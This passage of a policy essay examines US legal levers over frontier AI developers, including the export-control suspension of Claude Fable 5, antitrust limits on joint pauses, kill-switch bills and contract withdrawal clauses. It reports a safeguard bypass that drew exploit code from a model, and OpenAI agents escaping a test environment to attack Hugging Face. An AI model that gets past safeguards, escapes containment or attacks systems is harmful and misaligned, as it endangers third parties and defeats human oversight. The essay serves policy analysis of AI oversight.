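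The Defense Production Act (DPA) offers narrower protection. Section 4557 protects a company from damages and penalties for obeying an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. If a rated order made a developer serve the navy before a bank, the bank couldn't collect damages for the delay. But the section doesn't make the government pay anything. Two makers of Agent Orange that had contributed to a settlement with veterans asked the government to reimburse them, and the Supreme Court refused in *Hercules v. United States* (1996). The protection also covers only orders under the DPA, and officials used a different law to stop a model in June 2026.

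### The government stops Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model. Fable, the public version, had heavy safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to word requests so that Fable identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

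After learning of the Amazon report, the government sent Anthropic a directive at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, suspending access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Officials gave no specific details of their concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had issued the directive, and calls it the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

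Anthropic disputed the danger. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its older and smaller models. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing institute, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong."

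On June 26 officials let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations. They lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026), and customers got Fable back the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change on X (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

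Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an incentive to describe the flaw as minor. Officials were reasonably worried on June 12 because the model was three days old and nobody could be sure that a small bypass wouldn't lead to a larger one. But if older models could do the same thing, stopping this one provided very little protection.

When the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to new models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious bypasses, computing power for government tests, and work on a common industry standard. Some of this continued what the company was already doing. The rest reflects the government's leverage, because Anthropic was negotiating while its best products were off the market.

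An export rule was also a poor match for the danger because it depends on the user's nationality, and an American criminal can break into a hospital's network as easily as a foreign criminal can. The directive stopped Fable completely only because Anthropic couldn't tell its users' nationalities. A developer that checked passports could have kept selling the model to Americans.

Officials can also slow a release without an order. In May the companies agreed to let CAISI review their models before release, and the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* noted that officials were not blocking releases. By the end of June, officials had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A company can refuse a request, but after June 12 it would know what might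 follow if it did. A request also leaves very little for a court to review.

### Other powers to stop a model

**Powers that could stop a developer that wants to continue**

| Power | Who uses it | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Commerce Department | Cut off foreign users, including those in the United States, within hours | Depends on nationality, not danger |
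| Emergency economic powers | President | Block dealings in which a foreign country or person has an interest | Needs a foreign threat; exempts information |
| Federal consumer law | Federal Trade Commission | Seek court orders or settlements over unfair or deceptive conduct | Usually takes months or years |
| State law | Attorneys general and state agencies | Sue, collect incident reports and seek fines | Little direct power to halt a model |
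| EU AI Act | European Commission | Have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled in the EU | No effect elsewhere; excludes defense |

Export controls are the strongest of these powers because they work quickly and courts have little say. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department's export-control decisions from most ordinary judicial review, although a company can still bring constitutional claims. A willful violation is punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison, far more than under the Defense Production Act.

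The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 reaches further, but a president must declare an emergency over a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad. Even then, the president can't use it to regulate the exchange of information or informational materials. When Trump tried to restrict TikTok under the law in 2020, two federal judges blocked him partly because of this exception. A developer would argue that the exception also covers a chatbot's answers.

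The Federal Trade Commission can make a company delete a model, as it did in its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had trained facial recognition on its users' pictures. But that settlement came long after the conduct, and a company that contested the case could have kept it in court for years.

Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A violation can cost up to $1 million. The law doesn't let the state order a model off the market. Florida's attorney general has asked a court for something close to that in his suit to stop OpenAI's new products. Trump's December 2025 order told the U.S. attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order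 To Combat State AI Regulation*. The order doesn't cancel any state law, but a state that tried to stop a model could expect a federal lawsuit.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to ask the maker of a general-purpose model to withdraw it from the EU. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine would hurt the company, but the model could keep running in America.

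As of July, American law gave the government no power designed to stop a company from training a dangerous model or using it internally.

### Washington's response to the Hugging Face attack

About 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped a restricted test environment in July, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems. Roughly 95 percent were running an unreleased OpenAI research model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies considering a joint slowdown.

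No federal agency is publicly known to have ordered OpenAI to stop training or using the model. OpenAI's pauses were its own decisions. In June, by contrast, a bypass led to a directive within three days of the bypassed model's release, although Anthropic said the bypass exposed no unusual abilities.

The law explains some of this difference, because OpenAI's internal model had no customers to cut off. The Commerce Department could still have barred foreign employees from using it, which would have disrupted the company's research. OpenAI had also stopped some work on its own, so officials had less to demand. Favoritism is another possible explanation, since Anthropic was suing the administration while OpenAI was supplying it, but the request to hold back GPT-5.6 counts against this.

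The government's main public response came more than two months after the attack and covered the whole industry. On September 29, executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump has told agencies to use instead of artificial intelligence. The companies committed to "four layers of controls and audits," including their own evaluations, an outside firm's audit and a review by each board, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that they also promised to work to keep their tools from hacking into systems "in unintended ways."

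Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it seems to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. It may still have some indirect effect, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's broken public promise as deceptive. A signer that skipped its audits while advertising them would risk a case, if the commission wanted to bring one.

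On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo against Anthropic. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), which cites Reuters, the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and will also look at how companies report AI breaches and how the government could respond better with its existing powers. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due around the start of February 2027.

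El Cronista found nothing that gives the group a role in enforcing the accord. The group could still give a worried developer one place to call. But two of its four leaders represent the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon, so a developer that wanted a model withdrawn from a classified network would be appealing partly to the people who use the model. Clayton has emphasized speed, telling The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high."

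### Both want to stop while rivals continue

Suppose a developer and the government agree that nobody should train more capable agents until monitoring has improved. The developer could stop alone without an antitrust problem, but its rivals would catch up. If it agreed with them to stop together, they might all be violating the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

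Holland & Knight explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal without asking about their effects, but weigh benefits against harms when a restraint is part of a legitimate joint project. A pledge to slow down looks like a limit on output. A joint safety research program in which each company sets its own schedule looks like a legitimate project, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone slows down.

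Safety isn't a reliable antitrust defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the defense. An official's approval isn't enough either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Court held that oil companies weren't immune just because federal officials had known of their scheme and perhaps tacitly approved it. If a president informally asked the companies to slow down, the request wouldn't protect them if they agreed to do so together.

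Amodei therefore asked in September for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations," as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. AI companies have also approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of firms that want both new regulations and an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

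Their suspicion is reasonable, because a shared pause would keep the leaders ahead while their smaller rivals paid to comply with any new rules. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the Canadian developer Cohere, made this complaint within days of Amodei's essay. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, weakened the case for an exemption by saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been discussing safety for weeks and didn't need one.

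But talking about safety is different from agreeing to slow down. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves enough room for safety cooperation, and has offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. He pointed to a 2014 government statement that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the statement doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The critics are probably right that companies can share test results today, but they haven't shown that companies can agree on a pause without antitrust risk.

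A business review letter could reduce the antitrust risk. The companies describe their plan, and the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to sue. The letter doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can claim triple damages. Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but would welcome this kind of guidance. One warned that officials shouldn't weigh lost competition against safety at all, because doing so would invite every industry to offer a social justification.

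### How the Defense Production Act might cover a joint slowdown

Section 4558 of the DPA, which is already law, offers firmer protection. It lets competitors make "voluntary agreements" that would normally violate antitrust law, according to the Mercatus Center. The section would remain in force even if the Act lapsed in December. The government is now using it for a nuclear fuel consortium, which the Justice Department (2026) monitors with the Federal Trade Commission and the Energy Department.

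An agreement among AI developers would go roughly as follows:

1. The president, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for him, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense.
2. The official consults the attorney general and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission at least ten days before approaching the companies, and gets the attorney general's approval to hold talks.
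3. A federal employee chairs the meetings, and the government keeps a full record.
4. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The attorney general, after consulting the commission's chair, must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work.
5. The government publishes the approval, and officials monitor the companies while the agreement lasts, for up to five years unless they renew it.

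A company facing an antitrust suit could use the agreement as a defense for anything it did to carry it out, unless it had acted in order to break antitrust law. The section also offers a defense against contract claims when action taken under the agreement during an emergency was the main cause of the breach. A developer that missed a promised release date because of the pause might therefore have a defense if its customers sued.

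The agreement could cover a slowdown. It has to "help provide for the national defense," a phrase the Act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. Signers might promise not to start a training run above a certain size until government testers confirmed that the signers' agents could not break out of a restricted environment. They could argue that this protects power grids and hospitals from attacks like the one on Hugging Face. The agreement would not cover prices, customers, or products that pose no such danger.

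The objection is that officials have used the section to increase supply, as with reactor fuel or medical equipment during the pandemic, not to restrict it. A smaller developer or a disappointed customer could sue, arguing that Congress wrote the Act to increase production. No court has decided the question. The government's reading fits the text better, but a judge who looked to the Act's history might rule against it.

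Speed is a more practical problem. In late March 2020 Trump delegated the power to arrange an agreement on medical supplies, and the agreement took effect nearly five months later, in August. In a crisis, each company would have to stop on its own and hope that an agreement came before any of them restarted. The signers of the White House accord promised to meet regularly and set safety standards, but the accord probably gives them no antitrust defense in the meantime, because there is no public sign that officials followed the steps of section 4558.

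The largest obstacle to an agreement is that the president has to want one. Trump has said the country won't put on the brakes, and Ferguson, whom the attorney general must consult, is publicly suspicious of the companies' motives. Ferguson couldn't veto an agreement, and the risk of a foreign attack might change both men's minds. Even then, the agreement would bind only the companies that signed. Officials would need other powers, such as export controls on chips, to slow a Chinese developer or an American holdout.

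Developers that stopped would also need help guarding the models they had already trained, because a rival could gain more from a stolen copy while others had stopped. The FBI can investigate insiders, and intelligence agencies can warn a company that a foreign service is targeting it. Prosecution usually comes too late to prevent the theft. Former Google engineer Linwei Ding had already copied the files when prosecutors charged him in 2024 with stealing AI secrets.

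### Both want to continue and the public doesn't know

A developer might discover that its new model can find ways to shut down power stations. If an intelligence agency wants to use the model against an adversary, and the developer wants to keep its lead over rivals, neither has a reason to warn the people at home who depend on similar power stations.

The government has a serious argument for silence, since disclosure would tell the adversary what to repair. It has faced this choice for years with ordinary software flaws. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows for its own use. In April 2017, hackers published the agency's tool for exploiting it, and other attackers then used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Officials from several agencies now decide whether to keep each flaw they find secret or disclose it, under rules the White House published later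 that year. But those rules cover individual flaws, and a model that finds thousands of them is a much bigger secret to keep.

Most of the people who could learn of the danger couldn't tell the public:

- CAISI may have tested the model, but under a voluntary arrangement with the developer.
- The accord's outside auditors would probably report to the company, and no account of the accord mentions a duty to publish.
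- California's law covers certain incidents, so a dangerous ability might not count until something went wrong. Its definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out lawful activity by the federal government.
- The congressional intelligence committees could hear about it in secret, if officials or a whistleblower told them.

Investors might learn more, because a listed company can't mislead them about a major risk. But securities law has a national-security exception that lets an agency head, acting on the president's authority, excuse a company in writing from some duties to keep accurate books and controls. President George W. Bush gave that authority to the director of national intelligence in 2006, and Clayton now holds the office. The exception doesn't allow a company to lie to investors, but it shows that Congress expected some companies to have secrets with the government.

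No public evidence shows that a developer and an agency have hidden a danger like this, though there would be none if they had succeeded. The nearest known example is Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic itself announced the model's hacking abilities in April, but the public learned that the NSA was using an early version only because two people told Axios. If Anthropic had said nothing, outsiders would probably have first heard of the model through that leak.

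One of Anthropic's June commitments was to give the government its reports on how attackers misuse its models before publishing them. Early notice can help officials protect victims, and it doesn't give them a veto. But it does give them a chance to ask the company to leave something out, and readers of the published report wouldn't know.

### Nationalization

Some people think the state should own the most dangerous models. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the American government would end up running its own project to build superhuman AI, because no startup could be trusted with it or protect it from foreign spies. The country did something similar with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put nuclear materials and weapons under a government commission. A single owner could end the race between American companies,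 guard the weights with military security and pause development without an antitrust problem.

The main argument against government ownership is that a government-owned developer couldn't warn the public about a military use, refuse it or sue. The public would depend on Congress and whistleblowers, and the case in which the developer and the government both want to continue in secret would become normal. Ownership wouldn't stop a race with China, and could make it worse if Beijing saw it as a step toward a weapons program. Many researchers might also quit.

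No nationalization plan is public, and El Cronista notes that Trump has ruled out even federal regulation. A full takeover would almost certainly need an act of Congress, as Truman's failed seizure of the steel mills suggests. Compensating Anthropic's owners alone, at the company's November value, would cost about twice the annual defense budget.

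## Choosing rules that limit either side's power over the other

Nationalization would end the contest between developers and agencies by merging them. Less drastic rules would keep the companies private and limit what each side can do to the other. Congress would have to pass some of these rules, but purchasing officials and company boards could adopt others without a new law.

**Proposals compared, as of early December 2026**

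| Proposal | Who could adopt it | Whose leverage it mainly reduces | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons | Congress | Both sides' | Several bills; a milder version in the Senate committee's defense bill |
| Exclusion only after notice, and only for bad faith | Congress | The state's | Not in the main military AI bills |
| Duty to report safety findings | Congress | Developers', and the Pentagon's if Congress hears directly | In one Senate bill, without outside evaluators |
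| Whistleblower protection for cleared staff | Congress | Both sides' | Partial laws |
| Public reporting of defense revenue and terms | Congress, or companies voluntarily | Both sides' | Mostly voluntary |
| Independent control of the decision to pause | Company boards | The state's and investors' | Partial versions at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Escrow of a model | Purchasing officials and developers | Developers' | No public example for a frontier model |
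| Right to withdraw a faulty model | Purchasing officials and developers | The state's | No public example; White House policy points the other way |

### Legal limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons

A statute would answer the best objection to Anthropic's red lines, which is that unelected executives shouldn't set military policy. It would also bind every supplier. An "all lawful uses" clause doesn't cover a use that Congress has made unlawful, so a military unit blocked by OpenAI's terms couldn't give the same job to Grok.

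The most detailed limits are in the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill that Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced on June 2. The bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI to identify Americans in the United States across data sets, map their movements or give them threat scores. That would probably stop the intelligence officer who wanted a model to trace two million phones in a port city. She could try to use the bill's counterintelligence exception, but it requires a "specific, credible, and articulable threat" to the Pentagon's people, sites or operations. A general suspicion about port workers wouldn't meet that test unless, for example, the port handled military cargo.

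The bill would also ban weapons that choose and attack targets without further human input, with exceptions such as intercepting missiles. The Pentagon could ask Congress to approve another system by name, and the approval would expire after three years. But the limits cover only the Defense Department, so the FBI could still run the officer's search. Officials would also interpret the exceptions, often in secret, and the bill doesn't appear to let the people it protects sue.

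Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. The bill makes a named commander accountable for each engagement, however much the AI contributed, and bars an unmanned weapon that loses contact from picking new targets. It does not ban autonomous weapons.

Neither bill has left committee, so the annual defense authorization act is the more likely route. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's version largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the Pentagon would have to keep records of how it chose targets. AI could not decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The protections against domestic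 surveillance are less specific than those in the other Democratic bills, and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI.

The House version mostly requires the Pentagon to rewrite its own policy within a year. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) compare the two versions in *The NDAA* and suggest that if Congress chooses detailed rules, they should expire after a year or two so that it has to revisit them. This is a sensible way to keep fixed rules from outlasting the technology they describe.

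Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22. It also reports that, as of mid-November, the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version, and staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, people familiar with the talks in early December expected the final text as soon as that week. Until the text appears, it is unclear whether the weapons provisions survived.

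If Congress doesn't enact the bill by January 3, it expires and the new Democratic majorities start again. Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, so his text would probably return. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democratic majorities at about 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

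Advocates are pushing for more than the committee offered. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for strong limits in the final bill, and *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) argues that Congress's proposals leave important gaps in protecting civilians. Hegseth took the opposing view in his January memorandum, which held that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He has a point about weapons, since an enemy may not wait for a human decision, but battlefield speed seems a much weaker argument against limits on tracking Americans at home.

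### Exclusion only after notice

Congress could amend FASCSA to count a supplier's conduct as manipulation only if it acts in bad faith, and to exclude any limit it disclosed before the sale. This would protect the truck maker that disclosed its speed cap, while still covering a company that hid a shutdown switch.

Congress could also tighten the rule on notice. Officials who skip notice because a matter is urgent need only complete the missing steps "as soon as practicable." A fixed deadline would be better. For example, the supplier could have 14 days to see the evidence and reply, after which the exclusion would lapse unless the secretary renewed it.

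Anthropic and the trade groups that backed it in court would gain most from these changes. The government would repeat its argument that a supplier's motives don't matter to a soldier, but it could still refuse to buy the product. The changes could fail if officials cited secret evidence of bad faith that a judge was reluctant to question. They also wouldn't stop officials from using export controls or investigations instead.

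### Telling evaluators and Congress

Gillibrand's bill would require the Pentagon's frontier suppliers to report the theft of model weights within 72 hours. They would have seven days to report newly discovered deceptive behavior or anything else that puts military operations at significant risk. The Pentagon would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees.

The reports would go first to Emil Michael's office, and a developer might not want to give him a list of its model's faults after his memo against Anthropic. The bill also gives outside evaluators no role, so the department itself would judge warnings about tools it wants to keep using.

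A stronger rule would send the same report to the committees and a cleared evaluator at the same time. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, has cleared staff and doesn't depend on Pentagon money, though it has few people who could test a frontier model. RAND and similar research centers have more technical staff, but the Pentagon funds much of their work.

Trump, however, has directed federal contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests for information and work with it on them, according to a summary in Defense Daily's *AI-Focused Defense Firms Increase Lobbying Expenditures by More Than 60 Percent*. Congress could override that directive with a law requiring developers to report to it, though officials might argue that the president controls classified information. The requirement could also fail if developers, to be safe, reported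 every odd answer and a serious report went unnoticed among thousands.

Several bills combine reporting with a government power to stop a model. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes a bill, not yet written in full, with civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models." The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown and fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). The bill is in committee. It excludes incidents during structured testing and systems a company doesn't offer to others, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face attack that prompted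 it.

The kill-switch bill would also require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, but Trump's June memorandum forbids suppliers from disabling a model the military depends on. Congress would have to exempt copies on classified networks or decide which rule takes precedence. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that a more sweeping proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a federal department that could disconnect or disable dangerous models. That proposal is also still in committee.

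These powers would close a gap in American law but also give the state more leverage over developers. An emergency order should therefore expire within weeks unless officials show their evidence to a judge, which the Commerce Department never had to do when it stopped Fable 5.

### Protecting cleared employees

A company may prefer to keep quiet about a fault that one of its engineers discovers. Under 10 U.S.C. § 4701, a defense contractor can't punish an employee for telling an inspector general or a member of Congress about a serious danger to public safety connected with the contract. That section doesn't cover work for the intelligence agencies. A separate law protects employees of intelligence contractors but leaves enforcement to the executive branch.

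California's frontier AI law also protects some safety staff, though not when they report lawful federal activity. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would let employees of AI companies take a complaint to the Labor Department and then to court. That would help protect them from retaliation by their employer, but an agency could still end an employee's career by withdrawing a security clearance. Another law forbids agencies to withdraw clearances in retaliation, but employees can appeal only within the government.

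Congress could let a judge review whether officials revoked a clearance to punish a lawful report. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Egan* leaves room for this, since it describes judges as reluctant to intervene "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise." Intelligence agencies would object that trials expose secrets. A court could limit the hearing to the motive for the decision, but an engineer who lost a clearance might still be out of work for a year before winning.

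### Publishing the money and the terms

Accounting rules require a listed company to disclose when a single customer provides 10 percent or more of its revenue. Anthropic's government sales fall far below that, so it would not have to disclose them under this rule. Congress could require every frontier developer to publish its total yearly revenue from national-security customers, including sales through contractors, which would reveal very little to an enemy. It could also require a plain summary of the permitted uses and who controls the filters.

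Publication would help developers see what their rivals had conceded and show employees and investors how much their company had at stake. It would also fit Michael's wish to give every supplier the same terms. But a developer may not know how much of a Palantir contract pays for its model, and a summary can leave out an important clause.

Congress has recently reduced some disclosure requirements. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions in the Annual US Defense Bill* (Toh, 2025) explains that the fiscal 2026 act raised from $2 million to $10 million the contract size above which suppliers must certify their costs to the government, and exempted many technology firms altogether. The industry can also afford to resist such requirements. Defense Daily, citing OpenSecrets, reports that AI-focused defense companies spent more than $10 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026.

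### Who inside the company can order a pause

A board can give the power to pause to people who don't gain from the next contract. OpenAI has partly done this through commitments it made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California in 2025, under which its safety committee can halt the release of a model. Members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, but the trust's power has been to choose directors, not to order a pause.

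Boards and safety committees reduce the pressure that officials, investors and the chief executive can apply, but only if they can withstand opposition. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A safety committee that stopped a profitable model might meet the same resistance.

Defense work can create conflicts of interest on a company's safety committee. Paul Nakasone, the former NSA head on OpenAI's board, also joined its safety committee, and he might find it hard to judge a request from his old agency. But a committee without cleared members couldn't be told about a classified fault. The company could keep two or three cleared members on the committee, require anyone with recent ties to the affected agency to step aside, and publish how many times the committee met about a pause and how it voted.

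### Escrow

In software escrow, a neutral company holds a copy of a supplier's code and releases it to the customer if, for example, the supplier goes bankrupt. A developer could similarly deposit its weights, with the software and instructions needed to run them. The Pentagon would then have less to fear from a supplier's collapse and less reason to demand the weights under the Defense Production Act. A developer might accept this arrangement to keep officials from holding its weights in normal times.

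Escrow wouldn't have settled the Anthropic dispute, because the Pentagon already had a working copy of Claude and wanted different terms. The escrowed copy would also be a target for foreign spies, and officials might find it easier to pressure the escrow company than the developer. Splitting the decryption key between the developer and the escrow company would reduce both risks, but the developer could then withhold its share. The copy would also become outdated unless the developer kept replacing it.

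The fiscal 2026 act directed intelligence agencies to write model contract terms on data rights and on avoiding dependence on one supplier, as Toh notes, but it didn't require agencies to use them. Escrow would fit naturally in those terms. For ordinary office work, buying from several companies is simpler and probably safer.

### A clause for withdrawing a faulty model

The government can end most of its contracts whenever it likes. A standard federal clause requires the supplier to keep working while the two sides argue, although prototype agreements like those of 2025 can set their own terms. A safety clause would give the developer a narrow exit of its own:

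1. If the developer finds a fault that could kill or injure people, make the model act without permission or seriously mislead its users, it must warn the office using the model, the chief information officer and an outside evaluator within 24 hours. It must also explain how to reduce the danger.
2. The evaluator, whom both sides chose when they signed, tests the claim within seven days.
3. If the evaluator confirms the fault, the agency stops using that version within 30 days, or 90 days for uses it listed as essential when it signed. The developer supplies a corrected or older version and supports the faulty one until the agency has changed over.
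4. The deputy defense secretary may extend the deadline by 90 days at a time, after warning users and telling the armed services committees.
5. The developer may postpone a promised new version for safety reasons if it keeps supporting the old one.
6. The developer may not switch off the agency's copy, and may not use this clause to object to a lawful use.
7. Neither side may punish the other for a warning given in good faith. The agency remains free to buy elsewhere.

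The government objects that any exit right endangers operations. A commander who plans around a tool needs to know it will be available, and a supplier could exaggerate a fault to get a better price or win a policy argument. Congress has had similar worries. The fiscal 2026 act bars the Pentagon from buying missile interception as a subscription. According to Toh, the ban came amid fears that contractors could shut systems off for arbitrary reasons.

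The reply is that suppliers and agencies will sometimes part anyway, and a planned exit is safer than a disputed one. The removal of Claude was a disputed exit, with shifting deadlines and confused contractors. Under the clause, an agency would have a replacement version and a date, and its copy would keep running in the meantime. The reply has limits, since the clause wouldn't have applied to the red lines, and Anthropic cooperated with the handover without such a clause. But the clause meets the main military objection, because no developer could use it to stop a model during an operation.

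### Testing the clause

The clause helps with the model that makes up one translation in 200 after long use. The developer's warning goes directly to the office using the model, so the officer there can begin restarting it every two hours that same day. The evaluator runs the model without a break on 4,000 old messages that linguists have already translated, and finds close to 20 made-up translations. The agency then has 30 days to change versions, or 90 if it listed the translation work as essential.

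The deputy secretary could still extend the deadline repeatedly, and a court would probably award the developer only money. But a named official would have signed the decision, and Congress would know about it. The promise not to punish the developer is the weakest part, because a purchasing officer can't waive the secretary's power to exclude a supplier. The promise would offer little protection without the change to FASCSA.

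The clause is much less useful when a developer and the government both want to stop training more capable agents but rivals carry on. It lets the developer postpone its next version without breaching its contract, but it doesn't bind anyone else. If three developers discussed a pause and then sent matching notices, a court might find that they had illegally agreed to restrict output.

The Pentagon could do somewhat more as a buyer by refusing new model versions from every supplier until an evaluator confirmed that their agents couldn't escape a test environment. The antitrust risk would be low because one customer setting its own standard isn't an agreement among competitors. But the department would have to give up Hegseth's goal of using new models within 30 days of release. A developer that earned 1 percent of its revenue from defense could also ignore the standard and keep training models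 for its other customers.
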